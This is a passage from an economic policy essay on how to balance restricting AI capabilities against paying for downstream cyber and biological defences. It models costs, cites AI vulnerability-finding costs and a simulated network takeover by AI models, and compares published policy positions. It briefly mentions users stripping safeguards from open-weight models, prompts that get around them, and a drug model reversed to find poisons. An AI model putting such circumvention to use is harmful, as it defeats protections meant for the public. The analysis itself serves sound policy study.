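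Overlap between measures is a second source of error. A model that never learned to build attacks has fewer requests it needs to refuse. An analyst who tests refusals on an unfiltered model and then adds the benefit of filtering will therefore count some of the same delay twice. The safest approach is to estimate the cost and delay of whole packages, and to work out what each measure contributes by removing it from the package.

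Other countries' actions can change the curve more than any of this. In the illustrative table, the ban on open weights costs $120 million for each extra month. If a foreign developer releases an equivalent open model in the eighth month, the ban adds one month instead of five, and that month costs $600 million.

Raschka's figures show which countries could impose such a delay now. Suppose future releases follow the pattern of 3 December, when the best open model was Chinese and 93 days behind the frontier, while the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American ban on open weights would add no delay for anyone who can download the Chinese model. A Chinese ban would add 84 days, the gap between the two models. A ban by both countries would add more, but only while developers elsewhere remained further behind and the bans were enforced. Enforcement is already in doubt for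 chips. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that American rules ban it from having.

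## Estimating the cost of downstream defence

Defence mostly costs money and working time, which are easier to count than the discoveries lost to restriction. But a defence usually takes several steps to work and often protects against threats besides AI, and its price depends on how the analyst defines a unit.

### What counts as a unit of defence

An analyst can rank defences, like restrictions, by what each adds to the measures already in place. The cost of a defence should include staff time, upkeep and any disruption, such as downtime from a faulty update. Equipment that lasts several years should be counted at its yearly cost.

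The table applies this to the phishing illustration, where 16 attacks a year succeed and each costs $500,000. The other figures are also invented.

| Measure added | Extra cost per year | Successful attacks left | Cost per attack avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16 | – |
| Second proof of identity at login | $0.4 million | 11 | $80,000 |
| Faster installation of patches | $1.2 million | 7 | $300,000 |
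| AI scans of the companies' own code, with repairs | $0.9 million | 5 | $450,000 |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | $3.0 million | 2 | $1,000,000 |

The industry should buy the first three measures. If the number of attempts doubles and each measure still stops the same share, the cost of monitoring falls to $500,000 per attack avoided, and monitoring breaks even. Defence seems cheaper because the threat, M, has grown, although no price has changed.

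To keep M and d separate, the analyst should instead price proportional reductions in loss. The first three measures together cost $2.5 million and divide the loss by 3.2, which equals 2.2 units of defence in the baseline formula. The average price is therefore about $1.1 million per unit, regardless of the number of attempts.

### Finding and verifying software flaws

To repair a software flaw, someone has to find it, verify that it is real and serious, write a fix, and get users to install the fix.

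Finding software flaws has become cheap. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, an average of a few hundred dollars each. The run that found the worst flaw, which was 27 years old, cost under $50. But nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of finding that flaw was closer to the cost of the whole search.

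The cost of finding software flaws is still falling. Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, had several generally available models look for one critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the flaw was out of reach in May 2026, but cost $43 to find in July and $4 in September. Xint knew the flaw existed, so these figures leave out the cost of searches that find nothing.

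Verification is slower because it still depends on people. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that 62.4% of those were still rated high or critical after review, so confirming one serious flaw took an average of 1.6 reviews. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

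When nobody filters the findings first, maintainers have to do it themselves. The curl project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026 because so many were worthless. In April, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the reports had since become better and more numerous. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026).

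Better vulnerability reports have not reduced the work of verifying them. Stenberg's October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), puts verification at hours to days per report, with higher-quality reports taking longer. Many of the better reports describe a real bug that is not a security risk, and establishing that is harder than showing that a report is nonsense.

Suppose that a report takes eight hours to assess, that an hour is worth $100, and that one report in six describes a real vulnerability. Verification then costs $4,800 per vulnerability, several times the cost of finding it. Assessing one report a day takes 2,920 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Much of this cost appears in no budget because volunteers do the work. Mirko Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that maintainers of large projects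 named burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey.

### Fixing and installing

Stenberg says fixing a vulnerability is usually quick once maintainers have confirmed it. The best cost data on automated fixing come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams built systems that find and patch flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. The systems found 54, patched 43, and submitted patches in 45 minutes on average.

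DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of any single success, such as proving that a flaw exists, assessing a report or writing a patch, rather than the full cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, and their systems patched 43 planted flaws and produced 11 patches for flaws that nobody had planted. That is about $6,600 per patch, more than forty times the cost per task.

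Even $6,600 is only a rough guide. It overstates the cost of using a single system, because seven teams were searching the same code. The whole job would cost more, because the figure covers computing but not the time of maintainers, who must decide whether they can support a patch for years. The figure is also more than a year old.

Writing fixes no longer seems to hold defenders back. Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, has collected more than 40,000 findings since June and produced more than 2,000 patches. It reports in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) that responsible disclosure was the bottleneck.

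Users can leave a fix uninstalled long after the other steps are done. Chainguard chose 50 flaws for its first disclosures. Maintainers had already fixed all of them in the newest version, some of them years ago. Nobody had published a warning, so security scanners did not flag the old versions, which are still in wide use.

One person can find, verify or fix a flaw on behalf of everyone, but every organisation that uses the software has to test and install the update at its own expense. The total cost of installation therefore grows with the number of organisations.

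### When one step becomes cheap

The next table shows what happens if AI makes finding a hundred times cheaper and faster but changes nothing else. It assumes that 200 organisations each spend $100 on installing a fix. All figures are illustrative.

| Step | Cost per flaw, before | Cost per flaw, after | Flaws per month, before | Flaws per month, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | $10,000 | $100 | 20 | 2,000 |
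| Verifying | $4,800 | $4,800 | 60 | 60 |
| Fixing | $1,000 | $1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Installing | $20,000 | $20,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Whole chain | $35,800 | $25,900 | 20 | 60 |

The chain can handle only as many flaws as its slowest step. If faster finding triples output from 20 flaws to 60, verification becomes the new limit. Doubling verification capacity would then raise output to 80 rather than 120, because installation would become the limit. Spending more to find flaws even faster would not increase output.

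The total cost per flaw falls by only 28%. In the cube-root example, that fall in d lowers restriction from 9 units to 8. An analyst who counted only the cost of finding flaws would think that d had fallen a hundredfold and recommend 1.2 units. Reports of flaws found for a few dollars are therefore weak grounds for loosening restrictions, unless verification and installation have become cheaper too.

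### The cost of an attack

Attacks have also become cheap. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure.

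| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |

The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

The similarity between the $168 and DARPA's $152 means little, because the $168 is the price of taking over a whole network and the $152 is the price of completing one step in repairing a program. A defender also has to protect the network all year against every attacker.

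Conditions in the test favoured the models (Zeljka Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was disabled, the software lacked patches from September onwards, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, the network had no careless users and none of the outdated systems that most companies have. The result is good evidence that a well-designed network without active defenders is no longer safe, but we cannot use it to estimate the cost of breaking into one with active defenders.

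The time an attack takes may matter more to defenders than its cost. No company can make a $168 attack unaffordable to a criminal, but a security team that notices an intruder within a few hours would interrupt most runs of this length. Monitoring would therefore be more valuable than it was against attackers who could not get past the other protections. AISI's test had nobody watching for intruders, so it does not show how easily defenders would notice these models.

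In the models, a cheaper attack raises M and leaves d unchanged, because more attacks become worthwhile. Ignoring punishment, an attempt that has a 1% chance of success and costs $50,000 in expert labour is profitable only if the prize exceeds $5 million. If the same attempt costs $168, the prize need only exceed $16,800. Zhuo and colleagues argue that tailored attacks were once confined to valuable targets because labour was scarce, and that AI agents extend them to small and obscure targets.

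Other attack prices vary widely with the task. Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working attack in under a day for less than $2,000, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) cites a collection of earlier cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by up to a factor of a million.

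Defenders with access to such a model can test their own networks for the same few hundred dollars. This lowers the cost of finding weaknesses but not of repairing them.

### Three defences against biological threats

Defences against biological weapons differ in what they prevent and in how much they help against other dangers. Synthetic DNA companies can compare each order with the genes of dangerous pathogens and check the customer's identity. Governments can stockpile masks and other protective equipment, or monitor sewage and hospital patients for signs of an outbreak.

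| Measure | What it mainly lowers | Other dangers it covers | Largest costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Probability of an attack | Misuse without AI | Reviewing flagged orders, delays to research |
| Stockpiling protective equipment | Severity | Natural pandemics, laboratory accidents | Purchase, storage, replacement |
| Monitoring for outbreaks | Severity | Natural pandemics, laboratory accidents | Laboratories and staff |

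If the loss is a pandemic rather than a first infection, masks and monitoring also lower its probability, because they may stop an outbreak from spreading.

The cost of screening DNA orders includes the delays it causes as well as the direct spending. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies screen a million orders a year at $2 each and pay $100 to review each of the 1% that the software flags. The direct cost is $3 million. If each review also delays a legitimate laboratory at a cost of $500, the delays add $5 million. Better screening software could therefore save more by raising fewer false alarms than by costing less to run.

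Suppose a government stockpiles reusable respirators for 10 million essential workers at $40 each. If each respirator lasts ten years and costs $1 a year to store, the stockpile costs $50 million a year. A hundred monitoring sites at $400,000 a year each would cost another $40 million a year. Monitoring has little value unless an early warning leads to an early response, so an analyst should estimate the cost of monitoring and response together.

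Screening loses most of its value if one supplier doesn't do it, because attackers will order from that supplier. The cost of screening per unit of protection therefore depends on how many suppliers take part, and the last few to join may add more protection than all the others combined. Respirators, by contrast, protect the people who wear them whatever other countries do.

The stockpile could be worth buying even if AI posed no biological risk. Jones puts Covid-19 mortality at 0.3% and the value of a life at $10 million, so a similar pandemic would cost $30,000 per person. If the chance of one is 2% each year, the expected annual loss is $600 per person. Respirators that prevented 1% of that loss would be worth $6 per person a year, or about $2 billion a year in a country of 330 million. The 2% and 1% are assumptions, but the stockpile would still pay for itself if they were far too high.

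### Dividing the cost of a shared defence

To decide whether to buy a defensive measure, society should add up its benefits against every danger and compare the total with its full cost. This does not require dividing the cost among those dangers. But an analyst who wants to know how tightly AI should be restricted needs the cost of defence against AI in particular.

Suppose a stockpile costs 50 a year and prevents expected harm of 40 from natural pandemics and 20 from AI-enabled attacks. It is worth buying, although neither benefit alone would justify it. The table shows four ways to divide the cost.

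| Rule | Charged to natural pandemics | Charged to AI | Worth it for AI alone, at a benefit of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pays everything | 0 | 50 | No |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | No |
| Shares in proportion to benefits | 33.3 | 16.7 | Yes |
| AI pays what other benefits do not cover | 40 | 10 | Yes |

The first two rules lead to the wrong decision, but dividing the cost in proportion to the benefits always leads to the right one, because each share is then below the matching benefit exactly when the total cost is below the total benefit. It also divides the bill fairly between two agencies.

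The last rule is better for estimating the price d, because it measures what society gives up to get the protection against AI. Charging all 50 to AI would overstate this price fivefold and raise 1 + x by about 70% in the cube-root formula. If the benefit against natural pandemics were 60, the net price would be negative. Society should then buy the stockpile regardless of AI, and count it among the existing defences when estimating M. Only additions that AI makes worthwhile, such as better masks for a deadlier pathogen, would belong on the curve for defence against AI.

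Software defences also protect against threats other than AI. Backups protect against hardware failure, and fixing a security flaw stops human attackers from exploiting it too. Counting the full cost of such measures as a cost of defending against AI makes defence look too expensive and restriction too attractive.

### How errors in the estimates change the mix

The baseline formula for restriction is 1 + x = (Md/r²)^(1/3). Overstating the price of defence, d, eightfold doubles 1 + x, while overstating the price of restriction, r, eightfold cuts it to a quarter. An error in d would have to be 64-fold to change 1 + x by as large a factor as an eightfold error in r. For defence, errors in d have the larger effect, since 1 + y = (Mr/d²)^(1/3).

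In the next table, the true M is 1,000 and the true prices are 1. A planner makes one eightfold error, buys what seems best, and then pays the true prices.

| Error | Restriction, x | Defence, y | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 |
| Price of defence too high | 19 | 1.5 | 20 | 40.5 |
| Price of restriction too high | 1.5 | 19 | 20 | 40.5 |
| Threat, M, too high | 19 | 19 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
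| Price of defence too low | 4 | 39 | 5 | 48 |
| Price of restriction too low | 39 | 4 | 5 | 48 |
| Threat, M, too low | 4 | 4 | 40 | 48 |

The price of restriction has the largest effect on how much to restrict, but equal errors in the two prices cause the same loss to society. A planner who overstates the price of either measure wastes money on the other. Research money should therefore go first to the less certain estimate, after allowing for the cost of improving it. Underestimating a price is worse than overestimating it by the same factor, because the planner then buys far too much of the measure.

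Real curves rise in steps, so the symmetry need not hold. In the earlier illustration, restriction produced delays of 1, 4, 7 and 12 months at total costs of $5 million, $50 million, $200 million and $800 million. Suppose attackers with the capability would do $80 million of harm a month for a year, making M $960 million, and that defence costs $60 million a unit.

| Eightfold error | Delay chosen | Units of defence | True total cost |
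|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 2.3 | $382 million |
| Defence too expensive | 7 months | 0 | $600 million |
| Defence too cheap | 1 month | 9.8 | $676 million |
| Restriction too expensive | None | 3.0 | $420 million |
| Restriction too cheap | 12 months | 0 | $800 million |

Errors in the price of restriction again have the larger effect on how much the planner restricts, which ranges from nothing to a full ban on open weights. Overstating that price costs only $38 million here, because the planner buys a little more defence instead, while understating it costs $418 million. When defence is this affordable, the most valuable thing to learn about restriction is whether its most expensive measures cost more than estimated.

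No published study appears to estimate M, r and d in common units for any AI capability, so nobody can yet calculate a credible optimum. The first difficulty is estimating M. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI risk. Most work on catastrophic risks describes scenarios without assigning probabilities, which makes it hard to use for comparing safeguards.

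At present, a precise answer from the formula would mean little. If the baseline example's estimates of M, r and d could each be too high or too low by up to a factor of eight, the recommended amount of restriction could be anywhere from 0 to 159 units. Narrowing the uncertainty in each to a factor of two would still leave a range from about 3 to 24.

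## What AI policy proposals assume

Governments and developers have to set AI policy without credible estimates of M, r and d, so they rely on assumptions about all three. Four groups of writers make very different assumptions. Bernardi and colleagues want society to adapt to AI as well as limit its capabilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to keep catastrophic capabilities away from terrorists. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put resilience first, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. Most of the resilience measures they propose are downstream defence. Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025), in *Protecting society from AI misuse*, set out when society should restrict capabilities.

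None of them uses the notation of the models, so the table is a translation of their arguments.

| Position | Price of restriction | Price of defence | Irreducible loss | Cross effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardi and colleagues | Rising | Affordable if society prepares early | Possible for some risks | Mostly substitutes, but delay can help defence |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Bearable, because chips are physical | Very high for pathogens and old infrastructure | Large | Close to zero while defence achieves little |
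| Kapoor and Narayanan | High and rising, with a cost in liberty | Moderate, and lower with AI | Small, or too uncertain to act on | Substitutes, and restriction distracts from defence |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Low if the measure is well targeted | Depends on the misuse | Large for a few misuses | Substitutes for blocking, complements for tracing |

### Why dearer restriction favours defence

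Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to modifying AI capabilities, but they mainly argue that restriction is becoming more costly and less effective. More organisations can afford to train capable models, and some developers release models without safeguards. Small teams can cheaply strip safeguards from open-weight models, and users find prompts that get around them. Models also leak, as when Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta offered it to researchers.

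This argument works only if restriction and defence are substitutes in the economic sense. When the price of restriction rises from 1 to 8 in the baseline example, restriction in the best plan falls from 9 units to 1.5 and defence rises from 9 to 19. If the two were complements, a higher price for restriction would be a reason to buy less defence. Bernardi and colleagues can fairly reply that they meant the word in its everyday sense.

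They do give one argument that restriction and defence are complements in the economic sense, when they recommend that companies release frontier models in stages to give society more time to adapt. As in the defender-first window model, faster defence justifies a longer delay only if defenders are slow compared with the length of the delay.

Hendrycks and colleagues think restriction can stay affordable because AI depends on chips, which few companies can make. They propose that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, inspectors would check that the chips are still where the owner declared them, and a chip taken across a border without authorisation would disable itself. In support, they cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark scores.

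That is a good reason to watch chips at the frontier, but watching them does not keep an existing capability expensive. Even by the lowest estimate discussed earlier, the cost of training a model with a given capability falls about fourfold a year. Chip controls also cannot withdraw a model that has already been published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still reduce the risk from such models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

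The best reply to critics of Hendrycks and colleagues is that the proposals are more modest than the critics suppose. They call for security that can stop terrorists and insiders, but describe stopping a superpower's spies as implausible. They also include an international agreement not to release the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. Evidence on the burdens of restriction supports this agreement more strongly than it supports limits on hacking ability, because filtering information about biological threats out of training data places little burden on developers. Every country with a capable developer would still have to comply.

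### Relying on a single chokepoint

Kapoor and Narayanan describe the downsides of restriction in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology and concluded that its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. They argue that the effort was enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and public models are only months behind the frontier. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models and restrict open weights, and might go on to control what researchers can publish. The next powerful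 technology would lead to the same demands.

They do accept some restriction. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, and they agree that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

Their second objection is that restriction is brittle. If society relies on one chokepoint, a leaked model or a cheaper training method can remove all of its protection at once. The table illustrates this with invented figures, which exclude the costs of the measures. The yearly loss is 1,000 if nobody does anything, a working restriction cuts it to a tenth, and defence cuts whatever remains to a quarter.

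| | No restriction | Restriction that always works | Restriction that fails one year in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,000 | 100 | 280 |
| Defence | 250 | 25 | 70 |

Defence saves 75 a year if the restriction always works and 210 if it sometimes fails, so the restriction's brittleness is a strong reason to add defence. It is a much weaker reason to give up the restriction, which still saves 180 a year when defence is in place.

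But Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restriction draws attention away from defence. If a society with a brittle restriction builds no defence, it loses 280 a year, more than the 250 it would lose with defence alone. Their case for putting resilience first is therefore much stronger if restriction crowds out defence.

The American evidence on that is mixed. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an executive order that calls for tests to identify the most capable models. The order also directs the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and sets priorities for repairing them. Aspen Digital, however, complains that the government has put restriction first.

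Restriction can also increase the loss from a single failure. With fewer models on the market, more applications depend on each one. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one worm could infect a large share of them.

### Whether defence can keep up

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that defence cannot substitute for restriction, at least for the attacks they fear most. Treatments for an engineered pathogen would take far longer to develop than the pathogen takes to spread, and many natural viruses still have no cure. Power and water systems often run for years with known flaws, any one of which could be enough for an attacker, because operators cannot shut the systems down for repairs or because the software's maker has gone out of business. If an attack burns out a grid's transformers, replacing them can take years.

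They conclude that society should spread a dual-use technology widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. This rule treats restriction and defence as all-or-nothing substitutes, whereas in the cube-root example each improvement in defence would loosen restriction a little.

The evidence on software supports part of their assumption. Open-source projects took many months to fix flaws that Mythos Preview found in days. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Chrome as software that resists attack because it updates often. GLM-5.3 failed to break into Chrome, but it did break into Firefox, which also updates often.

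A recent warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supports both sides. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the centre's account of AI agents that attacked one organisation after another. The agents used common tools to exploit known weaknesses, but the attacks were faster and more persistent than before, at low cost. Hendrycks and colleagues could point to the known weaknesses that nobody had repaired. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that ordinary maintenance would have stopped the attacks, and that limits on the newest models would have come too late because the attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access.

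In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders. The 2026 essay gives the history behind this view. For years, security tools have been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. The transition to these tools was painful, though, and for a time teenagers could take down leading shopping sites.

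Kapoor and Narayanan have since become less confident. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say that they underestimated how fast hacking ability would improve, and that AI agents could plausibly upset the balance between attack and defence. They still want to respond mainly by helping defenders. The two sides now disagree less about the facts of computer security than they did in 2025.

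The proposals disagree more about biology. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an attacker with an AI model's instructions must still get materials, equipment and practical skill, and that society can intervene at each step. Such interventions reduce the chance of an attack but don't help much once an engineered virus is spreading. DNA screening is also fragile, because it needs every supplier to take part.

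The irreducible loss, M₀, then becomes decisive. If M₀ is larger than r in the earlier formula, resilience alone is not enough, because restriction is worthwhile even when defence is free and unlimited. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept that some attacks would do irreparable harm and still reject restriction, because they think it costs more than it would save. To answer them, Hendrycks and colleagues would need to show both that the danger is great and that a narrow restriction would cost little.

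### Restrictions that make defence work better

Anderljung and colleagues take a position between these two. They consider restriction justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and a targeted measure is available. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, an earlier summary for policymakers, Anderljung and Hazell advise preferring later measures where possible and say restriction is "less redundant" where those work badly, which implies that the two are substitutes.

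*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell 2023, the first version of the paper) gives a formula for the trade-off that multiplies two ratios. The first is the total harm of misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The second is the share of that harm the measure prevents divided by the share of that value it destroys. If the product is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than it destroys value.

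The filter in an earlier example cost legitimate users $222 for each malicious request it blocked. If a malicious request does $400 of harm on average, the harm is 1.8 times the cost of blocking it, and the filter is worth having. If better defence halves the harm to $200, the ratio falls to 0.9 and the developer should drop the filter.

Other restrictions mainly help later defences. For example, a developer can put an invisible watermark in the images its model creates so that social media platforms can recognise and label them. Suppose people post 100 harmful fakes, and platforms can catch 20 of them without a watermark and 70 with one. The watermark stops 50 more fakes, but only if platforms check for it. Cheaper checks therefore justify more watermarking, so the two are complements.

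Anderljung and Hazell say such measures have little or no effect on legitimate users, but this may understate the effect. Anyone who can download a model may be able to remove its protections, as users of early versions of Stable Diffusion did with its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Reliable logs of what a model produces require the developer to keep the weights private, so tracing can deprive people of all the benefits of open weights. Some fingerprinting methods work inside the weights and would avoid part of this loss.

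Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that developers can target misuse well, because a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a phisher. Anderljung and Hazell recognise this problem and suggest looking for suspicious patterns across many of a user's requests. This gives the developer more context, but it also means monitoring customers more closely. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that giving AI systems more personal data to help them infer intent creates privacy and security risks.

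Restricting an AI model can do only a little to prevent some misuses. In 2021, two researchers reversed a setting in a drug discovery model so that it looked for poisons. Running on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 candidates within hours. Anderljung and Hazell still favour restricting such models to reduce the number of people who could do this, but they expect controls on chemicals and laboratory services to matter more.

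### Why governments find restriction easier

A president can restrict a model by executive action, but resilience requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to change what they do. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the American government has become bad at this kind of work, because too many bodies can block a decision. They add that restriction is morally satisfying, since most of the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

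In the models' terms, the government faces different prices from society because users bear much of the cost of restriction, while spending on hospital security comes out of the government's budget. A government that considers only its own costs will therefore underestimate r and restrict too much.

Supporters of restriction can reasonably reply that if the legislature will not fund defence, then defence is expensive in practice, even if a better government could provide it cheaply. The best available policy may then include more restriction than the ideal one. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair ordinary policymaking, because every later technology will need it too. That could be right over twenty years, but hospitals could still be unprotected next winter.

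### What measurement could settle

Many of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could measure how long a criminal group takes to get an equivalent model, how long water utilities take to install a critical fix, and whether spending on defence falls after governments restrict AI. Evidence that criminals wait a long time would support Hendrycks and colleagues, while evidence that utilities install fixes quickly, or that restriction reduces spending on defence, would support Kapoor and Narayanan.

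The size of the threat is harder to measure before an attack happens. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and the British and American AI institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern. It also makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur. A credible concern is not a probability, so this doesn't give a planner a value for M.

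### Liberty and unlikely catastrophes

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government action more extraordinary the more it addresses harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. They would allow such action, but only with a stronger justification. One of their examples is encryption software, which the American government once restricted because criminals could use it. Courts and later administrations lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

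An economist could include lost liberty in r, which would lower the best amount of restriction without changing the method. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can put a value on lost liberty. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On that view, liberty constrains policy, and a small rise in M does not loosen the constraint.

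The best reply is that a successful attack would threaten liberty too. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to wider government surveillance. A narrow restriction now might prevent a much broader one after a disaster. But someone who distrusts the state may doubt that the restriction would stay narrow, and Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to track every advanced chip would give governments considerable new powers.

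The two sides also differ on how to treat catastrophes that may never happen. Kapoor and Narayanan reject using probabilities here because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Hendrycks and colleagues give more weight to irreversible losses. They cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

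A planner who refuses to estimate the probability of a catastrophe still has to decide whether to restrict AI. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion a year and could prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. A planner who rejects it is implicitly judging that the reduction is smaller, or that some principle outweighs the expected saving. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that people estimating honestly will land on both sides of such a threshold, and that restriction might raise the chance of catastrophe by keeping AI from defenders.
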